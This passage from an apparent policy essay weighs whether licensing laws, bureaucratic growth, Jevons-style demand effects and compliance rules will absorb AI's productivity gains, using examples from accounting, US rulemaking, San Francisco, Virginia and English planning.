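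Narayanan and Kapoor think that device regulation and the AI Act often require caution that is needed for safety anyway. They also expect that poorly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to make business sense. But their evidence on prediction tools may overstate the role of caution. Simple statistics often predict how people's lives turn out about as well as complex models, so organisations may keep the old methods because they work well enough.

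In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu explain why people might keep their jobs even if AI could do most of the tasks. They use the term "autonomy threshold" for the level of ability at which AI can work alone. Cruise control is below it, since a driver still has to steer, and a fully self-driving car is above it. The threshold is higher for messy jobs, which combine many tasks and depend on relationships. Monge points out that law and public preferences also help set the threshold.

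In a working paper, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model jobs as bundles of tasks. A bundle is weak if an employer can cheaply separate the tasks, and strong if separating them destroys value. In a weak bundle, AI takes over some tasks and the job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, AI helps with part of the work, but the worker still provides the whole service and keeps more of the revenue.

*The task is not the job*, by Garicano in Silicon Continent, compares travel agents and accountants. Employment of American travel agents is more than 60% below its peak around 2000, because customers could easily book flights themselves. The remaining agents sell planning and personal service, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. A 2013 study gave accountants a 94% probability of automation, but there are still about 1.6 million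 accountants and auditors, and official projections show their employment growing by 5% by 2034. Employment of bookkeeping clerks, whose work is easier to separate, is likely to fall by 6%.

The earnings figures need some care, because average pay at travel agencies would also have risen if the worst-paid agents had left. The law partly holds together the bundle of tasks that accountants do. They sign audits that banks and regulators rely on, and they are legally liable if an audit is wrong.

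Garicano argues that the same is true of managers. A firm needs someone to make decisions that its contracts don't cover, and other people accept those decisions partly because they can sue or dismiss whoever made them. Company registries, professional licensing and courts took centuries to develop for people, and nothing equivalent exists for AI. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire similar legal standing.

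Repealing licensing laws would therefore change less than Andreessen supposes, because an employer free to replace its accountants with software would still want someone to hold responsible when the figures were wrong.

### How much of the economy the barriers cover

Andreessen claimed in 2023 that AI was already illegal across most of the economy, but a count of protected jobs does not support that. EIG's *The Licensing Racket*, a podcast from an American economic research group, reports that nearly 30 million workers, about one in five, need a licence, more than twice the number who belong to unions. American governments employ roughly 23 million people. Licensed workers, union members and government employees would make up less than half the workforce even if no one belonged to more than one group, and the overlap is large, since many public school teachers belong to all three.

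The count leaves out some people whom other rules protect, such as rules that require a human to hear an appeal or be on site. But it includes many people who are free to use AI themselves. If one licensed architect using AI can do the work of three, licensing does not protect the jobs of the other two.

The ceiling formula for cost disease gives a rough idea of how much such barriers could limit output. Suppose the law permanently barred AI from a fifth of all tasks, and AI did everything else in unlimited quantities. The table shows the highest possible output, as a multiple of the starting level, for different values of s, the elasticity of substitution.

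| Displaced workers | s near 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can move into the reserved tasks | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Cannot move into them | 1 | 2 | 5 |

If displaced workers can move into the protected tasks, output can rise at least fivefold, so protecting a fifth of tasks would not come close to stopping growth. If licences keep those workers out, most of the gain disappears, and the law protects one worker in five while the other four lose their jobs and have no work left that AI could not do. This is close to the opposite of Andreessen's conclusion.

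Real licences delay people more often than they exclude them, since an office worker can train as a nurse in a few years. But Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* describes research by the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth, who attended hundreds of hours of licensing board meetings. She found that the boards, whose members mostly come from the profession's own associations, tend to raise barriers to entry over time and resist competition. Cosmetology boards, for example, tried to bring African-style hair braiding under their control.

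### Ways around the barriers

Licensing laws mostly restrict who may offer a service, so people can often get help from a general-purpose chatbot instead. New York's debt form asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. Few people know the word, but a chatbot can explain it in seconds. Andreessen said in 2025 that ChatGPT was almost certainly a better doctor than most people's own, but that it "can't be your doctor". Whether or not it is better, patients can ask it about their symptoms without anyone's permission.

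This route works for advice, but not where an institution requires a licensed person. A chatbot can suggest that a rash needs an antibiotic, but a pharmacy will normally require a prescription. Most of the benefit would also not show up in national output, because people who get free answers spend less on professional ones.

Competition between jurisdictions could remove the remaining barriers to AI, but results in the United States are mixed. Arizona and Utah both let companies not owned by lawyers provide legal services, as Curl and colleagues describe. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of authorised providers in Arizona grew from 19 to 136. In Utah it fell from 39 to 11 after the state's supreme court tightened the requirements, although the office in charge had received only twenty complaints. Lawyers and business groups had lobbied for limits in both states. But Utah has been bolder in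 medicine, and in January 2026 it announced a pilot in which an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, doubt that regulation could hold back AI for long if the gains were very large. They accept that governments could restrict the biggest training runs, which need huge, visible data centres, or ban unsupervised AI from courtrooms and hospitals. But training gets cheaper as algorithms and chips improve, so enforcement would need ever more surveillance. Countries that restricted AI would also fear falling behind militarily. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to be less like the regulation of nuclear power and more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

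Their closest historical parallel is England's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the country banned skilled workers from emigrating and banned machinery exports. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually gave up.

The parallel fits the spread of AI models better than their use in licensed work. A smuggler had to get a machine past customs only once, but an unlicensed clinic has to treat patients in the open every day. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they concede that it may delay AI's economic impact. A delay of ten or twenty years would matter a great deal to anyone choosing a career now.

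### What slower adoption prevents

Some of the delay prevents harm. The sepsis tool performed badly in hospitals after passing its maker's own tests. New York City released a chatbot for businesses without adequate testing, and it told them to break the law. In both cases, the mistakes did more harm than a longer trial would have.

The protection is harder to see in the debt cases. A defendant who loses by default because nobody was allowed to explain a form gains nothing from the rule that prevented the help. Curl and colleagues object mainly that these laws are vague and vary between states, which deters even careful newcomers.

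Strict rules can also help a technology spread. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, lost its permit and shut down, while Waymo moved more cautiously and now leads the market. Narayanan and Kapoor think Waymo succeeded partly because of safety, although the evidence comes from only a handful of companies. They also point to small drones, which few businesses used while the law was uncertain. After the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. In North Carolina, the surveying licence still limits what those pilots can sell.

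## The argument that institutions use up the time AI saves

Even where the law lets organisations use AI freely, sceptics expect paperwork to use up the time AI saves. Atlantico's *L’IA accélère la paperasserie, repensons les procédures* (2026) argues that AI may mostly help companies produce more administrative tasks, faster, without anybody asking what the tasks are for.

### Parkinson's law

The best-known version of this argument is a half-joking essay that C. Northcote Parkinson, a historian at the University of Singapore, published in *The Economist*. *Parkinson's Law* (1955) describes an elderly woman who spends a whole day sending her niece a postcard, a job that would take a busy man three minutes. If paperwork can stretch this much, the size of an office is a poor guide to how much work it has to do.

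Parkinson thought that offices grow because officials want subordinates and avoid rivals. An overworked official, A, could share the work with a colleague, but that colleague would then compete with A for the next promotion. A single assistant would be almost as threatening, so A asks for two, C and D, who keep each other in check. When C and D complain of overwork, each gets two assistants. A now has a staff of six and is almost certain of promotion.

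These seven people then make work for each other. A letter that A used to answer alone now goes to E, who passes it to F. F drafts a reply for C, who rewrites it and consults D. The file then comes back to A, who deletes the others' additions and sends the answer A would have written anyway.

Everyone in this office is busy, and they could all truthfully say that they spent any time they saved on other tasks, as most of the Danish chatbot users did. AI could make the problem worse, because circulating another draft would take the sender almost no time, while every colleague on the list would still have to read it.

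Parkinson's main evidence came from the British navy between 1914 and 1928.

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials in London | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

Parkinson anticipated the objection that aircraft and submarines had made the navy harder to run. He replied that new technology should mainly have added technical staff in the dockyards, but their numbers grew only half as fast as the number of officials in London. This reply is weak, because headquarters staff also had to plan for the new weapons and negotiate the contracts. The Admiralty had set up a war staff only in 1912, so it probably did more planning in 1928 than in 1914, and for good reasons.

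His other example has the same problem. The Colonial Office grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, although the empire was shrinking by the end. But in the 1940s Parliament had also begun to pay for colonial development on a large scale, and officials had to run those programmes and prepare colonies for independence. Parkinson counted staff, not letters answered or hours wasted. His figures show that an administration can grow while what it administers shrinks, but not whether the extra officials were doing useful work.

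### Niskanen's bureau

Parkinson explained why officials want more staff, but not why anyone pays for them. The economist William Niskanen offered an answer in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, power and perks grow with it. In his model, the legislature that funds the bureau does not know what the work costs and has no other supplier.

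Suppose a legislature values the first safety inspection of the year at $100, the next at $99 and so on, and that each inspection costs the bureau $60. A well-informed legislature would buy about 40 inspections for $2,400. In Niskanen's model, the bureau instead offers 80 inspections for $4,800, roughly their total value to the legislature, and refuses to offer fewer. The legislature accepts because the deal is no worse than having no inspections.

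Suppose AI halves the cost of an inspection to $30. A well-informed legislature would buy about 70 inspections and spend $2,100. The bureau instead offers 100 inspections for $5,000, although they cost only $3,000, and can spend the other $2,000 on larger teams and longer reports. The public gets a quarter more inspections, but the budget rises slightly when it could have fallen.

This argument assumes that the legislature can't find out what an agency's work really costs and never simply cuts the budget. But governments sometimes cut first. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) notes that American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI during the same two years that the president ordered large cuts to their staff. A government that sets the headcount in advance can keep the savings, though it may also lose work that people valued.

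### When cheaper paperwork means more work

Work can also grow without officials trying to create more of it. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that England burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because industries that previously could not afford steam power began using it. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically means using less of it. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) applies this passage to lawyers.

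Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use of something rises when its cost falls by one per cent. Suppose one person does all the work on a document, and AI cuts the time to a fraction c of what it was. If e is the elasticity of demand, then

number of documents = old number × c^(−e)

total hours = old hours × c^(1−e)

Total hours rise only if e is greater than one. If AI cuts drafting time to a tenth and e is 0.5, people write 3.2 times as many documents but spend 32% as many hours drafting them as before.

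Energy use has mostly stayed on the safe side of this line. Chang cites a 2016 review by Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, which found that people typically use up 20 to 40% of an expected energy saving by consuming more, with price effects adding another 20 to 30% in oil markets, so at least some of the saving survives, and possibly most of it. Roads are a better example for pessimists. Duranton and Turner found that traffic on American urban interstates grows about one for one with the length of road available, and most of those roads are free to use, as is writing to a public agency.

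But someone at the agency also has to read each letter, and AI may cut the reader's time by much less than the writer's. Suppose homeowners file 100 appeals a year against their property-tax assessments, and each appeal takes the homeowner ten hours and a city assessor ten hours. AI cuts the homeowner's time to one hour and the assessor's to five. If the elasticity of demand for appeals with respect to the homeowner's time is 0.5, the number of appeals rises to about 316. Homeowners now spend about 316 hours on them instead of 1,000, but assessors spend about 1,580 instead of 1,000, even though they work twice as fast and demand is fairly inelastic.

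In general, the receiver's workload changes by the factor

r × s^(−e)

where s is the sender's new cost and r is the receiver's new time per case, both as fractions of the old ones. The table shows this factor when the sender's cost falls to a tenth.

| Elasticity of demand | Receiver's time unchanged | Receiver's time halved | Receiver's time cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
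| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 16 | 3.2 |

The receiver can keep up only if it speeds up nearly as much as the sender, or if faster sending hardly increases demand. *The Government Doesn't Have the Roofing Permit AI*, a blog post, describes the worst case, in which citizens use AI assistants to file permit applications and information requests while agencies have no comparable tools.

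Total hours in the tax example fall from 2,000 to about 1,900, though they would rise if assessors had done more than about 54% of the work to begin with. Official statistics would make the result look worse or better than this, depending on the figure. They would leave out the hours homeowners save, because that paperwork was unpaid. They would also count the salaries of the extra assessors the city has to hire as extra output, because statisticians estimate government output mainly from pay.

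Demand may also respond less than the example assumes, because time is only part of the cost of filing. If a filing fee made up half of the homeowner's cost, AI could cut the total only to 55% of its old level. Appeals would then rise by 35%, and the assessors' workload would fall by a third. For many forms, the elasticity is close to zero. A household files one income-tax return a year and registers each birth once, however easy the forms become. Appeals, complaints, information requests and public comments have no such limit.

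### Contests

In a lawsuit, one side's filings give the other side a reason to file more. The economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests shows how this can use up a saving entirely. In the model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If two equally matched parties fight over $100,000, each does best by spending $25,000, whatever a page of argument costs. If AI halves the cost of a page for both sides, each files twice as many pages for the same $25,000.

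Suppose each side in a lawsuit spends $25,000 on filings. At $100 a page, each files 250 pages. If AI cuts the cost to $10 a page, each side files 2,500 pages for the same $25,000 and still wins half the time, but the judge has to read 5,000 pages instead of 500.

A party can gain if it alone has the cheaper tool. It then wins 91% of the time, and each side spends only about $8,300 because the weaker one has less reason to fight. But the weaker side then has a strong reason to buy the same tool, and once it does, each side spends $25,000 again.

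Real disputes are less extreme, since courts limit the length of filings and repeating an argument eventually stops persuading anyone. But something similar happens when American agencies write regulations. They have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones, and a court may strike down a rule if they don't. Caputo describes how experienced opponents flood the record with studies and objections that could support a lawsuit, and how agencies respond with ever more defensive documentation. The law requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but when the Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limit on fine particles in the air, changing one number took three years, drew 700,000 comments and involved a 200-page explanation.

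### Chang's forecast for lawyers

Chang expects AI to create more legal work than it removes. Cheaper services would bring in clients who now do without a lawyer, and existing clients would ask for more on each case. Courts and clients would come to expect the thoroughness that AI makes possible. Lawyers would also have new tasks, such as checking AI's output for errors.

Chang points to earlier tools that did not shorten the working day. After Lexis introduced computerised legal research in 1973, lawyers did more thorough research instead of billing fewer hours. Word processors made documents longer. Federal appeals courts had limited briefs to fifty pages, but in 1998 the rules committee concluded that computers had made the limit "virtually meaningless" because lawyers could fit so much more text on a page. Software for searching electronic records did not simplify litigation either, because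 parties had to hand over far more records.

These cases show that faster tools don't always shrink a profession, but the tools may not have caused these professions to grow. The economy and the volume of emails and regulations grew over the same decades. Chang's own account of energy use suggests that savings are rarely reversed in full.

The forecast is strongest on unmet need. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans get inadequate help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems. If AI cut the time per case by 80%, as in one of Chang's examples, and each problem took about as long as the others, total hours would rise only if lawyers took on more than five times as many of these problems. Low-income Americans would then get adequate help with over 40% of them instead of 8%.

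It is not clear who would pay for the extra legal work. Chang argues that the demand would come through legal aid clinics with fixed budgets, which could defend five tenants for what one used to cost. But if each case takes a fifth of the time, a clinic with five times as many cases needs the same number of lawyers as before. Most of the new work would fall to landlords who used to win by default and would now have to argue their cases, and to the judges who would have to hear them.

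Chang also expects cheaper compliance to lead to more rules. Legislators now hesitate to impose rules that are expensive for firms to follow. If AI made compliance almost free, they would lose that reason to hesitate, and each new rule would create more work in interpreting, monitoring and litigating it. Chang's example is American air pollution law. As control technology improved and became cheaper, regulators tightened standards and covered more pollutants, and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act ran to 328 pages. But some of this extra compliance work gave Americans something they wanted, cleaner air. And if AI handled the new rules as cheaply as the old ones, the added rules would not use up all the savings.

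### Broughel and Caputo on bureaucracy

In 2026 the economist James Broughel and the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo debated whether AI would make government better or only busier. Caputo had argued in an essay that bureaucracy would survive powerful AI and might grow alongside it. He defined bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale", so a larger bureaucracy with better tools could do all four better.

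In his law article, Caputo argues that agencies deal with problems that judges, legislators and the public cannot easily follow, so courts mostly check whether an agency followed the right procedure. These procedures have piled up, making government slow as well as hard to understand. Caputo thinks AI could make the substance of decisions easier to check. Software could group 700,000 comments by the objections they raise, so that officials answer each objection once. It could tell people whose disability claims failed what evidence was missing, instead of sending a standard letter. Agencies could also measure error rates across thousands of cases and correct a fault in all of them at once, which is hard to do when each official has different biases.

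In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) replies that Caputo describes what officials could do with AI but not what they would want to do. Broughel sits on the board of the Fulcrum Foundation, which works to reform state regulation, and he has long studied the costs of rules. He accepts that public comments can improve regulations. The Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 program offices, and almost all said comments had led to at least some substantive changes.

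Broughel thinks that AI could make public comments less useful to regulators by making them easy to write. A detailed comment used to take expert knowledge and perhaps a lawyer's time, so writing one suggested that the commenter had a real stake in the rule and something useful to say. Suppose an agency receives 50 polished comments, of which 40 contain real evidence. If AI lets people add 950 equally polished comments with no evidence, only 4% of the total are worth close attention. Officials begin to discount them all, and firms with real evidence have less reason to spend money on providing it. Broughel compares this to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will not pay enough to persuade owners of good cars to sell.

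One precedent is the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 repeal of its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that New York's attorney general found 18 million of the 22 million comments on the repeal were fake. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew their contractors were committing fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that another 7.7 million comments apparently came from a single college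 student in California who wanted to keep the rules.

This happened before modern chatbots, so AI did not create the problem. It is also better evidence about crude mass campaigns than about the detailed comments that worry Broughel. Software can sort millions of near-identical messages into a few groups, as Caputo suggests. But Schneier on Security (2021) warned that investigators caught these fakes because they were crude, and that AI could produce just as many convincing ones. Sorting would then help less, because every comment could raise a slightly different objection that the agency might have to answer.

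The repeal also supports Broughel's other point, that public procedure often has little to do with how officials decide. The commission voted 3–2 along party lines for repeal, and honest comments probably would not have changed any votes. If an agency has already made up its mind, AI can write a better justification without improving the decision. Broughel therefore wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for results.

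Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, says that the Trump administration already uses AI in rulemaking. Government Executive (2026) reports fears that the results may misrepresent how many people from a particular group took part. A biased summary would be a problem for Caputo's plan even if every official meant well.

In his reply, Caputo concedes that agencies may use AI for show, and that greater capability may not make them more accountable unless the law changes. He thinks the incentives could still improve, because Congress, courts and the public could also use AI to examine decisions directly. His article proposes that courts defer to agencies that test their AI systems properly, which would give officials a selfish reason to do it. Agencies would have to keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and updates, but Caputo expects one set of tests to serve many decisions, so this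 new compliance work should grow more slowly than the number of cases.

Broughel's argument about officials' motives is more convincing, since nothing in Caputo's plan forces an agency to change its mind. Caputo's case is stronger for routine decisions such as benefit claims, which have correct answers that an auditor can check. If a bureaucracy grew but wrongly refused fewer disabled people, it would have put the saved time to good use, even though its payroll would have grown just as Parkinson described.

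### Claims people were always entitled to make

The same difficulty applies to extra filings. Broughel values the effort that commenting used to take because it deterred people with nothing to say, but it also kept out people with little money. A tax appeal that takes ten hours deters a nurse working double shifts more than a landlord with an accountant, whatever the merits of their cases. When AI makes appeals easier, some of the new ones will come from people whose tax bills were already too high.

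The results of the appeals can help tell the two apart. Suppose 40 of the original 100 appeals succeeded. If 126 of the 316 succeed after AI arrives, the success rate is still about 40%, and the old ten-hour burden was keeping out people with equally good cases. The assessors' extra hours then go toward making tax bills accurate. If only 45 succeed, the city is spending 580 more hours a year to correct five more bills. Success rates can mislead if overworked assessors start to approve everything, so somebody would also have to recheck a sample of the decisions. The numbers of court filings, medical bills and letters to public bodies are already rising in some places, but these counts alone cannot distinguish between the two possibilities.

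## The argument that AI will make red tape cheap

Optimists expect AI to remove paperwork faster than institutions can create it. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Georgetown University law professor Ohm (2025) makes the boldest prediction, that AI will bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most rules as imposing no compliance burden.

Ohm reasons that compliance work is mostly legal work of a simpler kind. American law schools train compliance specialists in about a year and lawyers in three. If AI can do a good part of what lawyers do, it should be able to do an even larger share of what compliance staff do. But the length of a degree is weak evidence for this, since people learn to drive in a few months and it took decades to develop computers that could drive.

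Ohm's main example is the EU's AI Act, which critics have called cripplingly burdensome. The Act is as long as a novel and much harder to read. Developers of high-risk systems have to record what each system is for, how they built it and what data they used, and write instructions for customers. A language model can read the whole Act in seconds and draft these documents. Ohm claims AI can at least partly automate every obligation in the Act, though he accepts that cybersecurity will need human experts for now.

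A lot depends on how much "partially" covers. A company that has to describe how it tested a system for bias must first test it, but AI can write a convincing description whether or not anyone tested the system.

Ohm's argument about small firms is stronger. Working out what a law requires costs a company of ten people nearly as much as a company of ten thousand, so cheap AI advice would help the small company more.

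### Work that AI can and cannot take over

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) makes the more modest claim that AI will reduce compliance costs in some cases. Cullen O'Keefe generally favours more regulation of AI and Kevin Frazier less, so neither side can easily dismiss their proposal as a trick.

Proponents of this argument expect AI to track changes in the law, turn new requirements into company procedures, draft and file reports, train employees and correspond with regulators. For AI developers, it could also run many of the safety tests that a law might require. But it can't guard a data centre, replace human testers where a rule specifically requires them, or shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a model's release.

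Ohm also lists some work that will be hard to automate, such as review by a company's board, consultation with the public and compliance with badly drafted rules. The larger difference is that Ohm's compliance costs exclude any change in behaviour or design that a rule demands, while O'Keefe and Frazier include the cost of redesigning a product to meet a standard. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, Ohm counts the police department's paperwork but not the cost of removing the cameras. His near-zero forecast therefore covers only paperwork, and a rule could still be expensive to follow.

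Nuclear power is one of their examples. Quality requirements raise the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete by an estimated 23% and of its steel by 41%. AI could write many of the quality records, but people would still have to test the steel, and suppliers would still have to meet the higher standard.

### Rules that wait for the technology

If a government imposes a rule in 2027 because it expects AI to make compliance cheap by 2030, firms pay the full price for three years. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work.

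Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and that make it at least 50% likelier that an amateur could engineer a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Human experts now do much of the work of assessing models for this danger, which a small company may be unable to afford. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which

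- could tell whether the law covered a given model;
- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- was available to every affected firm for at most $10,000 per model;
- explained its result clearly enough for a person to review.

Proving that a test meets the second condition would be hard. To be 95% confident that the test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, the Secretary would need to try it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous and see no misses, because a test that missed 1% would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 300. Nobody has such a collection, and building one would itself be dangerous. Experts would also have to assess all 300 models by hand to establish the right answers, which is the expensive procedure the test is supposed to replace. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that somebody could also use the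 finished test to train a model to be better at making pathogens.

The price cap is easier to verify, but it covers only the vendor's fee. A firm's total cost also includes its employees' time, which is very uncertain. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) asked three chatbots how many hours of work a proposed federal reporting rule for AI developers would create in its first year. They answered 280, 380 and 1,140, while the official estimate was 333. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that measuring what AI saves would be difficult.

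An official could also refuse to make the finding. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, admit that nothing in their sample text prevents an administration opposed to regulation from delaying it for years. And a dangerous model could arrive before a reliable test for it. They think this is less likely when the danger comes from the model's general ability, because an AI too weak to automate compliance is probably too weak to do great harm.

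Triggers would work better for routine paperwork. A customs agency, for example, has millions of past declarations with known outcomes, so it could measure an AI system's error rate on them in an afternoon.

### Using AI to find obsolete rules

Governments can use AI to cut the number of rules as well as the cost of following them. San Francisco's laws and resolutions run to about 16 million words, and nobody had a complete list of the reports they require city departments to write. Researchers at Stanford University's RegLab built a tool called STARA that divides a legal code into provisions, attaches the definitions and cross-references each one depends on, and has a language model classify them. According to *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025), the tool found 528 required reports. Their number had more than doubled since 2000, while the city's workforce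 had grown by about 10%.

The city attorney's staff checked the list by hand and asked departments which reports they still needed. They then proposed deleting or merging 36% of the requirements the city could amend. One of these required a report on newspaper racks every two years.

The ordinance took more than a year to pass, and by then it was 362 pages long. Several members of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors said they couldn't make sense of all the changes. One of them, Myrna Melgar, used the chatbot Claude to understand it, according to Mission Local (2026), a local news site. An earlier Mission Local (2026) article quotes her asking whether the city still needed to track whether women earn as much as men. The supervisors restored some reports, including one on domestic violence data, and passed the rest of the ordinance 7–4 in July 2026. Over objections, they kept a change that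 reduced audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years.

AI made the search much less work, and the city attorney, David Chiu, said his office would probably never have attempted it otherwise. Deciding which reports were red tape was still slow and political. The 36% figure comes from the tool's makers and the city, and it is a share of requirements, not hours of work.

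A state could save more by abolishing a few expensive reports than by abolishing hundreds that nobody writes. The Stanford team has since scanned 500 million words of state law, as SIEPR's *How AI is helping states cut through decades of red tape* describes, and found that 30% of California's continuing reports may never have been completed. Deleting those would save no time. By contrast, a single report took 3,500 staff hours, about two years of work for one person, and cost more than $870,000.

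Virginia claims the largest savings. *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* reports that the state has streamlined more than 35% of its regulatory requirements, saving Virginians $1.4 billion a year. These are the state's own figures, and the paper's author, Reeve Bull, ran the office responsible. His office used AI to find rules that went beyond what the statute required and to compare Virginia's rules with other states'. If Wyoming requires half as many training hours for a profession, with no sign of worse results, officials can ask whether Virginia's requirement is too high. The software could also produce a rough estimate of a rule's costs and benefits in about 20 seconds, or a fuller one in 15 to 20 minutes. Where it found no source, it made an educated guess.

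Most of Virginia's savings came before the AI pilot began in July 2025. By then, the state had already streamlined 26.8% of its requirements and was claiming savings of over $1.2 billion a year, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to 'supercharge' streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025). Only about a quarter of the cuts and a seventh of the savings came later, and officials would presumably have made some of those without AI. Virginia is therefore better evidence that a determined governor can cut rules than that AI can cut them.

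### Permits and waiting

England's government is trying AI on planning applications and the public's responses to them. In Greater Cambridge, planners worked with the University of Liverpool on a tool that groups and summarises comments on local development plans. The housing ministry, which funded the project, reports that in a first trial the tool cut the time needed from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes (MHCLG, 2026).

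A saving this large could offset a large increase in AI-written comments. By the formula for the receiver's workload, if AI cut the effort of writing a comment to a tenth, the planners' sorting time would rise above its old level only if the elasticity of demand were more than about 1.8. But the tool only does preparatory work for the officers' analysis, and they still have to weigh each serious objection.

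A second tool, Extract, turns old planning maps and documents into usable data. MHCLG (2026) reports an expected saving of about 255 hours for the average council, or seven weeks of one officer's time, and 250,000 hours a year nationally. These figures seem inconsistent, since England's little over 300 councils would save only about 80,000 hours at that rate. MHCLG notes that i.AI, the government team that built Extract, also published the evaluation of it.

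The most ambitious project is a prototype that summarises homeowners' applications and gives planning officers an initial assessment. Eichler (2026), in *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*, reports a target of halving the typical decision time from eight weeks to four. Trials began only in May 2026, under an £8.2 million contract with Google and the AI company Faculty, and the UK government (2026) plans a national rollout from 2027 if the trials succeed.

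Paperwork takes up little of the eight weeks. According to MHCLG (2025), planning software in Lambeth saves officers 35 minutes on each homeowner's application, about 40% of the time they spent validating and assessing it, so they must have been spending roughly an hour and a half on each one. For the rest of the eight weeks, the application waits for an officer to become free or for other people to respond.

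AI can shorten the queue for planning decisions by letting officers handle more cases, but English councils normally have to give neighbours 21 days to comment. A four-week decision would leave one week for everything else. Deciding in under three weeks would require a change in the law, which would leave some neighbours with too little time to object.

American builders wait much longer. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that a typical 20-unit apartment building takes 4.6 years from application to completion in cities such as Los Angeles and New York, and two years in cities such as Phoenix. If permitting explains the same share of this gap as it does of the gap between slow and fast cities in general, it accounts for about nine to thirteen months. Faster plan checks could save only part of that time. Los Angeles County is testing an AI tool on homes rebuilt after fires that can check room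 sizes, stairs and smoke alarms, but the county says it can't yet check structural calculations or electrical and plumbing plans (Los Angeles County, 2026).

Governments could also write rules that computers can apply directly. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which software first identifies who a rule applies to, what they must do and which exceptions exist. Programmers then turn the most precise rules into code that approves an application, rejects it or sends it to a person. Researchers at Imperial College London published part of the British Nationality Act as a computer program in 1986, and the company Symbium now does something similar for solar panel permits in California.

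Writing rules as code works for a rule that panels must sit a metre from the roof's edge, but not for one that an extension must suit the character of the street. Chaudhri and colleagues would keep the written law authoritative and treat the code as an aid. They also warn that automating a bad rule may entrench it, and that fixing some delays requires changing the law. For example, a legislature could have applications approved automatically when the agency misses a deadline.

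### Citizens' unpaid time

The economist Diane Coyle thinks official statistics will miss much of the benefit, because they leave out nearly everything people do without pay. *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* (Coyle, 2026) cites the journalist Annie Lowrey's estimate that Americans spend an average of six working days a year dealing with government bureaucracy. If AI halved this, the average American would gain about 24 hours a year, or more than 1% of a full-time working year, but labour productivity would not change.

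People already seem to want this help. Google's ATLAS project, which Coyle advised, compared the topics Americans discuss with the Gemini chatbot to official data on how Americans spend their time. The share of conversations about government services and civic duties was nearly 20 times the share of time people spend on them. This doesn't measure how many hours people save, since one visa application might lead to a dozen questions.

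Some gains could make the economy look smaller. Coyle's example is a British lawyer who charges £12,000 to handle a dead parent's estate. If the family does most of the paperwork with a free chatbot, the lawyer's fee disappears from GDP. The family is probably better off, but it has also taken on unpaid work, and the statistics don't count the benefit or the work.

Coyle criticises governments for using AI mainly to save their own money. An office that makes applicants do its checking will look more productive, even if the applicants lose more time than its staff save. To tell whether red tape is shrinking, governments would have to measure the hours spent by both staff and applicants.

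### Whether cheap compliance leads to more rules

Ohm welcomes the prospect that opponents will no longer be able to object to a new rule's compliance costs. But that objection has also stopped some bad rules, and without it, new rules could use up the savings from AI, as Chang fears.

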